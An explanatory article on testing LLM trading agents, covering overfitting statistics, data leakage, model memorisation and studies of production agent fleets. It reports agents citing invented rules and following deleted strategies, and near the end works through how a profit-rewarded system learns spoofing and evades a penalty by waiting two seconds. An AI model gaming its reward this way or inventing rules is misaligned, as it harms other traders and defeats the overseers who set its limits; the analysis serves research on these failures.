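Bailey and colleagues calculate that, with five years of data, 45 independent trials are enough to produce an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1. Many investors would be pleased with that ratio, and a search can run 45 trials in minutes.

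### The Deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this into a test. The Deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds the expected best of that many skill-less trials:

Deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ( (SR − SR₀)·√(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − g₃·SR + (g₄ − 1)/4·SR²) )

SR is the strategy's measured Sharpe ratio per period, such as a day. SR₀ is the expected best Sharpe ratio from the previous formula, in the same units, and T is the number of periods. Φ converts the result into a probability.

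The denominator adjusts for returns that are not normally distributed. Skewness, g₃, is negative when extreme losses outweigh extreme gains. Kurtosis, g₄, is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme days are more common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis make a good Sharpe ratio less certain, so they move the probability towards 0.5.

When daily returns are close to normal, the denominator is almost 1, and annual figures give nearly the same answer. Suppose the best of 100 trials has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over four years, and s is 0.5. The threshold is 1.27, so the calculation is (1.5 − 1.27) × √4 = 0.46, and Φ(0.46) is 0.68, which is below the usual pass mark of 0.95. If the operator had tested only this strategy, the threshold would be 0, and the same backtest would pass with Φ(3) = 0.999.

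A value of 0.95 does not mean that the strategy has a 95% chance of making money, because the formula does not account for how plausible the idea was beforehand or whether the market will change.

Some research loops use a fixed threshold instead. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) describes an agent framework that accepts a factor when its t-statistic, the average return divided by its standard error, is at least 3. A strategy with no skill passes about once in 740 trials, so a search with 50,000 independent trials of such strategies would accept about 67.

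### The probability of backtest overfitting

The probability of backtest overfitting measures how often the best candidate on one part of the data falls into the worse half on the rest. It requires the returns of every candidate, including the rejected ones. The calculation has five steps:

1. Cut the search period into equal blocks, for example 16.
2. Assign 8 blocks to a selection half and the other 8 to a test half. There are 12,870 ways to do this, and the next two steps apply to each of them.
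3. Find the candidate with the highest Sharpe ratio in the selection half.
4. Rank that candidate against all the others in the test half, counting from the worst, and divide its rank by the number of candidates plus one. If it comes third from the bottom among nine, the result is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3.
5. Calculate the share of the 12,870 splits in which this number is 0.5 or lower.

If the candidates differ only by luck, winning in one half does not predict performance in the other, so the probability is around 0.5. A higher figure suggests that the search picks strategies that then do worse than a typical candidate. A low figure shows only that the winner tends to stay ahead of the other candidates. All of them, including the winner, may still be bad.

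### A search that recorded every trial

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) applied both measures to a language-model research loop. The system logs every strategy its agent backtests, so the trial count does not depend on anyone's memory. The agent builds strategies from an approved list of inputs and operations and never sees the held-out period.

In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading the stocks of 453 large US companies. The prompts rotated through 20 hints, such as momentum or low volatility. The strategies could trade the 200 stocks with the highest recent trading volume, a list that the system updated every 21 trading days. The simulation charged commissions, spreads, price impact and the cost of borrowing shares. The search used data from 2017 to 2021, and the held-out period ran from 2022 to 2025. The log contained 102 trials,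 including reference strategies.

The best strategy bet against recent price moves, based on how far a share had risen or fallen and how unusual its trading volume was. Its Sharpe ratio in the search period was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts. A researcher could easily have presented this result as a success.

The trials had a spread of about 0.48, and for 102 trials the bracket in the formula is 2.54, so the threshold was 1.21. Over five years, (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 = 1.07, which gives a Deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86. The strategy failed. In the held-out period, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it returned 4.7% over four years while the equal-weight portfolio returned 40.8%.

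The probability of backtest overfitting did not give the same warning. It was only 0.01, because most of the other candidates lost money and the winner stayed ahead of them. In a later experiment with 39 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), it was more useful:

| Search | Trials | Best Sharpe ratio in the search period | Probability of backtest overfitting | Held-out Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
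| GPT-4.1, US shares | 102 | 1.69 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, US shares | about 80 | 0.44 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, ETFs | 20 | 0.37 | 0.80 | −0.23 |

No strategy that an agent discovered passed the tests, but some passive portfolios did, so the tests do not reject everything. In the ETF experiment, which had nine held-out years, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.53), and an equal mix of all 39 funds had a Sharpe ratio of 0.71 (0.07 to 1.46). Both intervals exclude zero. These portfolios passed because markets rose over a long period and nobody had to select the portfolios from a search.

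In the same nine years, a portfolio with random weights made 23%. A profit on held-out data is therefore weak evidence of skill.

Gencay also included his own gold trading system, which he had developed before the study. As a single trial, it needed almost no correction for multiple testing and so had a lower threshold to clear, but it lost 13% in the held-out years while gold gained 257%.

The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher. It uses daily data, and the agents had no access to news or company accounts. Neither model was the strongest available in August 2026, so a better model with richer data might have found something that passed. The main held-out result, 0.18, is imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.80 to 1.14.

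### Leakage

Corrections for the number of trials assume that each backtest is sound. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass all of these corrections and still show materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtest programs. Leakage, the use of information that was not available at the time of the simulated trade, is a more serious problem.

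Gencay tested what the statistics could catch by planting a strategy that used the next day's return. The strategy passed every statistical test, with a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 in the held-out period, and a Deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00. The held-out data could not expose the strategy because they contained the same leak.

Smaller leaks of future information produce results that are more believable than a Sharpe ratio of 35. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) used headlines from 2026 to test a rule that buys a share for one day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% per trade when the backtest used each headline's publication time and traded at the next opening.

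The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed. Matching headlines to prices by date let the rule trade at a closing price set before the news came out. On those headlines, the rule appeared to earn 1.03% per trade, but it would have lost 0.08%.

A list of shares can also leak information about the future. Wang's benchmark contains 56 companies that are large today. In 2020, an equal investment in each returned 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. No investor at the start of 2020 could have known which companies would be on that list. The company list in Gencay's study has the same flaw, which probably helped the agents.

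Many studies of trading agents do not report basic precautions. Xia and colleagues found that 48 of the 80 tested systems in their survey had controls for companies that later failed or left the market, and 50 had a split between earlier and later data.

An operator can prevent some leaks by restricting the inputs a strategy can use. The agent in Gencay's study could not build the planted strategy because its allowed inputs did not include the next day's return. A written instruction to avoid future data is weaker, because the agent can still access the data.

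The operator can also test for leaks of future data. Wang picks a day, replaces all later prices and headlines with random ones, and replays the agent's recorded answers. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, there is a leak. The check caught all 48 leaks Wang planted when it used days on which the agent made decisions. When it used days at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

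### What a language model remembers

A language model's training data can leak future information into a backtest even when the market data are clean. If the training data include reports that a share soared in 2023, the model may buy that share in a simulation of 2022. Writing the strategy as code does not solve this, because the model can use the same information to choose rules that would have worked.

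One test checks whether the model has memorized past price movements. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any market data. The correlation between the model's ranking and the actual one was 0.69. Its answers had the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero.

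This does not prove that the model uses its memory when it trades. Researchers can investigate that by running the agent over the same period with and without identifying details. Wang's blind version replaces company names with codes and dates with day numbers, rescales prices to start at 100, and masks names in the headlines. A difference between the two runs shows how much the identifying details affect the agent's trades.

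That difference may not come from memory, since hiding a company's name also hides what it sells. Similar results do not rule out memory either, because a model might recognise the crash of 2020 from the prices alone. Data from after the training cutoff avoid both problems, but only a few months of them exist for a new model.

### A longer test of published agents

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) re-tested two trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent. The original evaluations each covered about six months and five or six shares. A list that short can easily consist of companies that researchers already know did well.

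Li and colleagues first repeated a test covering October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's published Sharpe ratio for trading Tesla was 2.68, but in the new runs it was 0.93 with one language model and 0.40 with another. Part of the gap may come from details that the earlier studies left out, such as exact trading costs.

They then extended the test to 2004–2024 and chose shares by fixed rules from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the market. These are average results per share for a random selection and for a selection of past winners:

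| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, random shares | Annual return, random shares | Sharpe ratio, past winners | Annual return, past winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 6.7% | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| ARIMA, an older statistical forecasting method | 0.26 | 6.9% | 0.54 | 13.3% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.10 | 14.0% |
| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.1% | 0.03 | 3.6% |

FinAgent had the highest return among past winners, but its Sharpe ratio was well below that of holding the same shares. Its estimated alpha there was 6.6%, which could easily be luck (p = 0.35). Neither agent had statistically significant alpha in the analysis.

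The agents traded too conservatively in good years. When the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, FinAgent had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.12, compared with 0.61 for buy and hold. In years when the index fell by at least 20%, the averages were −0.38 for FinAgent, −0.97 for FinMem and −0.28 for buy and hold. The bear-market figures are weak evidence, because the index fell that far in only one calendar year of the period, 2008.

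The language models' training data probably covered much of the test period. Li and colleagues argue that such leakage would favour the agents, so it cannot explain why they did badly. The study is strong evidence against the claims made for these two agents, but weaker evidence about current ones, because it used models from the GPT-4o generation and agents that traded one share at a time.

### How many years a test needs

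Even a perfect backtest of a single strategy may contain too little data. The t-statistic grows with the square root of time:

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

A t-statistic of about 2 is the conventional minimum for a single test. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs (2 ÷ 0.6)² = 11.1 years to reach it. With a true ratio of 0.3 it takes 44 years, and with a ratio of 2 it takes one year.

These figures describe the average case, so after 11 years a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 has only an even chance of showing a t above 2. For an 80% chance, it needs about 22 years. If the strategy is the best of many, the operator also needs a higher t. *Backtesting*, an article by Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu, explains that a researcher who tries 100 variables should expect some to show a t above 2 by chance.

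Making more independent bets shortens the time a strategy needs to reach a t-statistic of 2, because luck averages out across the bets and the annual Sharpe ratio rises. A high-frequency firm that makes thousands of trades a day might have a Sharpe ratio of 6, and would then reach that level in about six weeks. Recording prices every minute instead of every day does not shorten the time if the trades stay the same.

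A slower strategy has no such shortcut. In Gencay's ETF experiment, a well-known strategy that buys funds after they have risen returned 55% over nine held-out years. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.49, which gives a t-statistic of only about 1.5.

Language models are hard to test on long samples without leakage, because they may have memorized data from before their training cutoff. Data from after the cutoff avoid this but cover less time. With six months of such data, a model needs a Sharpe ratio of 2.8 to reach a t-statistic of 2. In a two-week contest such as Alpha Arena, it would need about 10.

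### Whether the correction is too strict

The Deflated Sharpe ratio uses a threshold calculated for independent trials, but the trials in a search often resemble each other. Strategies that use 20-day, 21-day and 22-day averages count as three trials but make nearly the same trades. Counting all of them can set the threshold too high and lead the operator to reject a good strategy.

Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence is conservative and suggest estimating a smaller number of independent trials. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) gives one formula:

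effective number of trials = N² ÷ (sum of all squared correlations)

The sum includes the correlation of each strategy with itself. Suppose 100 strategies form 20 unrelated groups of five identical strategies. The sum is 20 × 25 = 500, so the effective number is 10,000 ÷ 500 = 20. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) also uses an effective number in its version of the Deflated Sharpe ratio.

Counting trials differently would change Gencay's main result. The 99 valid strategies from GPT-4.1 used only 22 different sets of inputs. If the search counts as 22 trials and the spread stays the same, the threshold falls from 1.21 to about 0.93 and the Deflated Sharpe ratio rises from 0.86 to about 0.96, so the strategy would have passed. Its poor held-out result suggests that the stricter count was better here, but one case isn't enough to show which count is right. The effective number of trials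 may also not be 22, since strategies with the same inputs can behave differently.

The formula already corrects for some kinds of similarity between candidates. If they all rise and fall together, their Sharpe ratios lie closer together, so s is smaller and the threshold is lower. Reducing N as well would correct for this similarity twice. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested 901 versions of one strategy that trades PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a Deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.42, so the threshold must have been only slightly above 0.28. For 901 independent strategies, it would have been about 1 even with ten years of data.

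A very broad count of trials can set the threshold too high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counted 545 trials, although most of them measured something other than a Sharpe ratio, and had 139 days of test data. The threshold for one of its strategies was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, which hardly any strategy could clear. The short test caused most of the problem, since even ten trials would have put the threshold at about 2.1 per year.

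The pass mark of 0.95 is also stricter than it sounds. To reach it, a strategy must beat the expected best by about 1.6 standard errors. If 102 independent strategies with no skill were tested over five years, the best of them would pass in about one search in 700, rather than one in 20.

The Bonferroni correction is a simpler alternative that multiplies the probability of a lucky result in one test by the number of tests. Gencay's best strategy had a t-statistic of 1.69 × √5 = 3.8. A strategy with no skill would do that well about 0.008% of the time. Multiplying by the 102 tests gives 0.8%, so the strategy would have passed at the usual 5% threshold. An operator who chooses the correction after seeing the results can therefore decide whether a strategy passes. To prevent this, operators need to fix the method and the rule for counting trials before the search.

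Recorded trial counts may also be too low, because a language model's training text includes strategies that other people selected after their own searches, often on the same market history. An agent that proposes a well-known momentum rule logs one trial, but the rule is well known partly because it did well on those data, and the agent's backtest log doesn't include the earlier trials.

The other objection, that failing the test does not prove a strategy has no skill, is correct. After a search of 100 independent trials on five years of data, a strategy needs a measured Sharpe ratio of almost 1.9 to pass. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would reach that only about 0.2% of the time. The test therefore rejects nearly all moderately good strategies along with the bad ones.

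Gencay's repeat experiments show that a failure can be hard to interpret. Five shorter searches with GPT-4.1 each ran 18 trials, and the five winning strategies had Deflated Sharpe ratios between 0.15 and 0.29. All five then returned 26% to 33% in the held-out period, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. But these results cover the same four years, three of the strategies were nearly identical, and the equal-weight portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 and a higher return. The gains may reflect some skill or just a rising market.

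An operator can still have good reasons to trade a strategy that fails the test, such as evidence from other markets or a convincing explanation of who loses money to it and why they keep trading. The decision then depends on those reasons, and the high Sharpe ratio from the search adds little. Trading the strategy with a small amount of money produces new data without leakage, but a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 will still take about eleven years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

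## What deployed agents do with timing, position size and exits

An agent may have to trade for years before its returns show any skill, but its habits show much sooner. Each order records when the agent traded and how much it risked, and a fleet of agents can place thousands of orders in a few weeks. In September 2026, DX Research Group (DXRG), which builds trading agents for cryptocurrency markets, published a record of two such fleets, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026).

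### Two fleets of retail agents

The first system, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users funded 3,505 accounts with real ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and a separate agent traded each account. The agents could buy and sell 12 memecoins, tokens people trade mainly for speculation, and paid 2.3% in fees on every trade. Users could change their agent's settings or pause it but could not pick trades. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value.

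The second system, DXAP, started in June 2026, and the record covers it until mid-August. Users created at least 500 agents, of which about 100 were active at a time. They traded perpetual futures on the Hyperliquid exchange. Most agents traded at live prices in simulated accounts that started with $10,000.

Both systems had five sliders, each running from 1 to 5, for trading frequency, risk tolerance, trade size, holding period and diversification. Users could also write a strategy in their own words.

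DXRG built both systems, and outsiders can see only summaries of DXAP's data. DXRG's finding that the agents lost money is credible, since the company had little reason to invent it. Its main conclusion, that the software around a model determines behaviour more than the model does, is more convenient for a company that builds such software. The simulated accounts also traded under easier conditions than real ones, because every order went through at the current price. According to the paper, the real-money trades on DXAP came from 6 of 19 users. This suggests a small group of people configured hundreds of agents, so the agents' habits may partly reflect theirs.

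Retail agents in crypto markets say little about institutional systems, which trade other assets under independent risk controls.

### How the agents chose their leverage

A perpetual future is a contract that follows the price of an asset, such as bitcoin, and never expires. The trader deposits money, called margin, to cover possible losses. Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the asset's price.

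An agent that deposits $1,000 as margin and chooses a leverage of 5 gains or loses as much as someone who owns $5,000 of bitcoin. A 10% rise earns it $500, and a 20% fall would lose the whole $1,000. Shortly before that point, when the remaining margin drops below a required minimum, the exchange forcibly closes the position, which is called a liquidation. Each DXAP position had its own margin, so a liquidation cost the agent that margin but not the rest of the account.

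The user's configuration affected leverage more than market conditions or the agent's recent results did. Each step on the risk slider raised leverage by 0.425 on average, so moving it from 1 to 5 added 1.7. Fixed differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage.

Barton and colleagues found that when users named a leverage in their written strategy, agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The leverage figures therefore only partly support the paper's conclusion that settings and software matter more than anything users write. Users could set the risk through their settings or their written strategy, and in either case the agent rarely adjusted it to the market.

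The clearest evidence is a comparison of 6,400 closed positions, sorted into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had varied over the previous 24 hours. Median leverage was 5 in every group. The daily figures below multiply the hourly standard deviation by √24, which assumes that price moves in different hours are independent:

| Group | Hourly standard deviation | Daily standard deviation | Daily standard deviations in a 20% fall | Positions that ended in liquidation |
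|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 1.5% | 13.3 | 0.7% |
| Second | 0.49% | 2.4% | 8.3 | 2.2% |
| Third | 0.70% | 3.4% | 5.8 | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 4.6% | 4.3 | 3.9% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 6.0% | 3.4 | 3.6% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 8.6% | 2.3 | 4.3% |

A leverage of 5 therefore carried very different risks for different assets. A fall that removed the margin was about 13 times an ordinary daily move (one standard deviation) for the least volatile assets, but only about 2.3 times for the most volatile. To keep the same distance of 13 standard deviations on the most volatile assets, an agent would have had to cut its leverage from 5 to about 0.9, which means not borrowing at all.

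The formula for a risk-averse investor, w = μ / (λσ²), would reduce the position even further. Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest, so with the same expected return the position should have been about 1/32 the size. Instead, the median position rose from $3,500 in the calmest group to $5,000 in the most volatile.

The risk of liquidation was probably greater than the table shows, because the simulation liquidated positions roughly twice as late as Hyperliquid would have. If that means a fall of about 10% would have triggered liquidation there, the most volatile assets were only 1.2 daily standard deviations from it. The median also doesn't show how aggressive some positions were. A 20% fall is so unlikely for the least volatile assets that most liquidations in that group probably involved leverage well above 5.

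### Where the liquidations came from

Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing positions. Agents that combined a momentum strategy (buying what has recently risen) with the highest trading frequency had 128 of these liquidations (62%) but about 11% of all positions. About 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of the others.

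Neither of these settings is described in terms of risk, so an operator who watched only the risk slider could have missed the most dangerous agents. Momentum strategies at lower frequencies had no liquidations in 411 positions.

The 128 liquidations were spread over 70 agents, so a few broken agents cannot explain the result. But users chose their own settings, and those who wanted a fast momentum trader may also have written more aggressive instructions. The data therefore don't show that lowering the frequency slider would have prevented the losses.

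DXRG also tried to make agents more careful by telling them to calculate and state, before each trade, how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents did so in only 45% of entries, and they chose the same position sizes whether they stated the distance or not. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the rest. Barton and colleagues think that agents mostly stated the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade. This is plausible but untested, because nobody assigned the statements at random.

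### When settings and instructions conflict

A user might set the frequency slider to its lowest level but write "trade at every opportunity". According to Barton and colleagues, the slider took precedence in such conflicts in DX Terminal Pro, while the written strategy did in DXAP.

The first half of this finding needs qualification. At the activity slider's lowest setting, agents with insistent written strategies traded on 3.95% of the occasions when they could act, compared with 1.51% for the others. The slider kept trading rare, but the insistent text still more than doubled how often agents traded. An earlier DXRG paper, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), also explains that high-priority written strategies could override the slider's guidance on how often to trade.

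That paper shows why such conflicts are hard to predict. The software turned the slider settings into sentences in the prompt, where they competed with the user's text and everything else the model read. The sliders did not directly limit what an agent could do, and only a few limits, such as the maximum trade size, worked outside the model.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects in tests before the launch:

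- A sentence about the 2.3% fee originally stood in the eighth paragraph, and agents mentioned fees in 3% of their explanations. After it moved to the first paragraph, they mentioned fees in 74%.
- The developers added minimum percentages for how often agents at each activity level should hold off trading. Agents treated the numbers as targets, and those at the highest activity setting then traded less than those at the middle one.
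- Agents read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold equal shares of each token, and some traded constantly to keep the shares equal.
- High-priority strategies were supposed to override the general guidance on how often to trade. When they came after that guidance in the prompt, the guidance still accounted for 68.6% of decisions not to trade.

Agents also followed rules that nobody had given them. In one early test, 57% of decisions to sell cited an invented rule, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". Changes to the prompt reduced this to 3%. In the live run, invented claims still appeared in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later. Deleting an instruction from the settings does not necessarily remove it from an agent's memory. In DXAP, one agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and still cited that strategy three weeks later.

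Users who gave concrete instructions, such as a condition for selling, made a profit 4.2 times as often as users who simply asked the agent to outperform. This fits the other evidence that agents interpret vague goals unpredictably. But the comparison was not randomised, as stated in the earlier paper, and users who write precise rules may also know more about trading.

### Getting out of a position

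Barton and colleagues argue that DXAP's agents fail to take available profits. In 43.2% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours of entry, yet almost half of those positions closed at a loss.

This sounds like a serious failure, but prices that moved at random would have produced nearly the same figure. If a price has no trend, the chance that it is up by at least 3% at some point in a day is about

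2 × [1 − Φ(3% ÷ daily standard deviation)]

This gives 5% for the least volatile group in the table, 73% for the most volatile, and an average of 42% across all six. So the agents were not finding unusually good trades and then wasting them. Some of the gains may also have come after the agent sold, since the median position in a later sample lasted only about two hours.

A test of fixed exits gives better evidence. Barton and colleagues compared the agents' results with what the same positions would have earned if they had been sold automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The fixed exits would have improved results by an average of 0.39 percentage points per position (95% interval 0.21 to 0.57). About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. Without the liquidated positions, the improvement was 0.17 points, with an interval that only just excluded zero.

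The automatic exits reduced losses, but none of the 16 exit rules in the study produced a reliable profit. Setting the stop further away for the most volatile assets, so that ordinary price swings would not trigger it, made results worse.

Another fleet used automatic exits from the start. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026), the company Hygentra examines four of its own agents over six and a half months. For each position, the language model chose the asset, the direction, a stop and a profit target, and ordinary software placed the orders. The agents closed 2,627 positions, 18% of them with real money.

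Of the money lost on losing trades, 97.5% was within the stops that the agents had declared. Much of this was due to the software, which closed positions without querying the model again, though Hygentra presents it as evidence of discipline. The most active agent kept to its stops and still lost 0.043% per trade after fees.

An agent passes Hygentra's test if its typical stop is nearly the same distance away in calm and volatile markets, but Barton and colleagues list stops that ignore volatility among DXAP's defects, although wider stops did not help in their own test. An agent that keeps its stop distance constant is consistent, but the distance may still be a poor choice.

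Automatic exits failed in both fleets for reasons unrelated to the models. In one 48-hour period, a software quota left 24 of 35 new DXAP positions without protective orders. At Hygentra, a configuration flag switched off automatic stops and profit targets from 13 to 25 August, about a third of the time that the agents were trading real money.

Agents that choose their own exits may also have human biases. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that language-model traders tend to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it (the disposition effect), even after accounting for what the agents expected prices to do next. The effect may depend on the set-up, because the agents in Wang's stock-market benchmark tended to sell shares that had fallen furthest below their highest price of the past year.

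### Buying after a rise and selling after a fall

DXAP's agents tended to buy what had just gone up. They chose assets that had risen more than 0.75% in the past hour about 2.5 times as often as random selection would have. Prices had risen 1.4% on average in the four hours before entry, and their average move over the next four hours was indistinguishable from zero.

Part of this habit came from the information agents received. Their prompt listed the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded assets. Agents made 46.5% of their entries in these assets, compared with 8.9% under random choice. They picked the third-biggest gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was in a similar market position but not on the list. The developer's decision to show three gainers instead of four therefore changed what the agents bought. In DX Terminal Pro, where all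 agents read the same market data, they could also crowd into a single token within an hour.

Stock-trading agents showed a similar pattern on a slower timescale in Wang's November 2026 benchmark, rta-bench-1. The benchmark replayed the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market from January to November 2026, showing agents each headline only after its publication time. The agents started with $100,000. Once every five trading days they chose among 56 large US stocks, and they could hold at most ten of them. In the main test they could not borrow or bet on falling prices. Their orders filled at the next morning's prices, with costs included.

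Wang ran six small and mid-sized models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta 91 times in total, and compared each run's returns with its exposure to the overall market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. No run had statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any one run, because a year of data could reliably detect only an alpha of about 14% or more. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes a general ability to pick good shares unlikely.

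The agents' timing in the 2020 crash was poor:

| Date in 2020 | Market | Average share of the agents' money in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Peak before the crash | 69% |
| 23 March | Lowest point | 14% |
| End of June | After most of the rebound | 42% |

The agents had sold most of their shares by the lowest point of the crash and then missed much of the recovery. Selling during a crash is not necessarily a mistake, since nobody knows at the time how far prices will fall. The prompt may have contributed by labelling the market with terms such as "risk-off". A single crash cannot show whether agents generally behave this way, but their individual sales were also poorly timed. Over all three periods, the shares they sold beat the S&P 500 by 0.32 percentage points in the next five trading days.

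Agents in a live test generally bought as prices rose and sold after they fell. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 language models live prices and news for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. The models divided simulated money among 15 US shares and cash, and separately among contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. During a rally in technology shares in late August, the average cash holding fell from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days. After a sharp drop on 10 October, most agents moved money back into cash.

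All 21 models made money in shares, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%, but only four made money on Polymarket, where returns ranged from −58% to 21%. GPT-4.1 had the best result in shares and lost 34% on Polymarket. Results in the two markets were almost uncorrelated, so a model's success with shares was no reason to trust it with a different kind of asset.

Fifty days are also too short to establish skill. GPT-4.1's Sharpe ratio of 2.64 in shares gives a t-statistic of only about 1.2, and it was the best result among 21 models. The simulation's formula did not subtract trading costs. Yu and colleagues argue that the models did more than guess, because delaying their decisions generally lowered returns, but a two-day delay slightly improved returns in shares.

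### What a rule in the prompt can change

Wang also tested whether written rules make agents safer. He added one rule at a time to the prompt of GPT-5.6 Luna and compared each result with a run that had no such rule. The test used nine shares and index funds and six pairs of runs per rule. The figures are average changes in percentage points, and maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a previous peak:

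| Added rule | Share of money in stocks | Maximum drawdown | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at least 30% in cash when the market is uncertain or risk-off | −30.3 | −9.4 | −5.6 |
| Always hold 30% in cash | −36.7 | −12.7 | −4.2 |
| Always hold 50% in cash | −49.6 | −18.4 | +0.1 |
| Sell a share that falls 8% below its purchase price | −10.4 | −5.0 | −4.9 |
| Put at most 25% in one share | −7.6 | −3.0 | −8.1 |

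The cash rules reliably made agents invest less, and their largest losses shrank accordingly. None of the changes in return was statistically significant. The cash floors helped in the falling market of 2022 but reduced returns by more than 20 percentage points in 2020, when the agents had less money in the market during the rebound.

No rule led to better choices of what to buy. The stop-loss and the limit per share may have led to worse choices, which reduced returns by an estimated 5.8 and 5.2 points respectively. An operator can therefore use such rules to decide how much an agent invests, but should not expect them to improve its strategy.

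The agents followed the cash rules much more reliably than DXAP's agents followed the request to state their liquidation distance. One likely reason is that a cash rule tells the agent what to hold, while stating a distance requires no change to the trade. However, the two tests used different models and markets. Even a rule that worked in all six pairs might fail in a situation the test did not include. An order limit enforced outside the model does not depend on the agent following its prompt.

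Language models do not seem to always choose the high leverage seen on DXAP. In another of Wang's experiments, three models could hold positions worth up to twice their capital, but none used the extra borrowing. The accounts held positions worth 47% of their capital on average.

Users may push for more risk than the model would take on its own. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer who built a trading agent with Claude and gave it $100,000 in simulated money. The agent kept choosing large, stable companies, and Nesler repeatedly overrode it to get riskier trades.

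## Manipulation and rule-breaking that nobody programmed

An operator who rewards a system for profit also rewards illegal ways of making it, unless the reward function excludes them. The standard example is spoofing, or placing orders to move the price without intending them to be filled.

Suppose a system has to sell 1,000 shares. It first places large buy orders just below the current price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids, so the price rises by $0.05. The system sells its shares and cancels the buy orders, earning 1,000 × $0.05 = $50 more than it would have without them. Sometimes another trader sells to the system before it can cancel, and it has to resell the unwanted shares. These accidental fills cost $20 on average.

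If the reward counts only sale proceeds and trading losses, the false orders raise it by $50 − $20 = $30 per sale. Their misleading effect on other traders does not change the reward. Training therefore reinforces the false orders as it would any other profitable action, and the system can learn to place them without a concept of deception.

Researchers use the term "specification gaming" when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designer did not want. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an analysis by the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM), illustrates this with a boat-racing game in which an AI agent that was supposed to win the race ignored the finish line and drove in circles to collect bonus points. The experiment was OpenAI's, though the AFM credits it to Google DeepMind.

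### What a penalty changes

The operator can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the system spoofs. If false orders add $30 to the reward per sale and the penalty is $40, spoofing lowers the reward by $10, so the system does better without it. Álvaro Cartea (2020) modelled an investor who also weighs the gains from spoofing against the expected fine. In the model, the investor spoofs less when the expected fine is higher.

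A fixed penalty can fail in several ways:

- If the program that applies it recognises only half of the false orders, the average penalty is $20, and spoofing still raises the reward by $10.
- If the system sells 10,000 shares, the same price rise is worth $500. With accidental fills still at $20, the reward favours spoofing by $440 even after the penalty.
- If the penalty applies to buy orders cancelled within one second of a sale, the system can learn to wait two seconds.

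Charging for every cancellation would close the last loophole, but it would also penalise ordinary trading. Market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell, have to cancel and replace their orders as prices change. The charge also would not stop a system from buying real shares to start a rally, or from spreading rumours, because it covers only the conduct that someone thought to describe.

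### Manipulation in simulated markets

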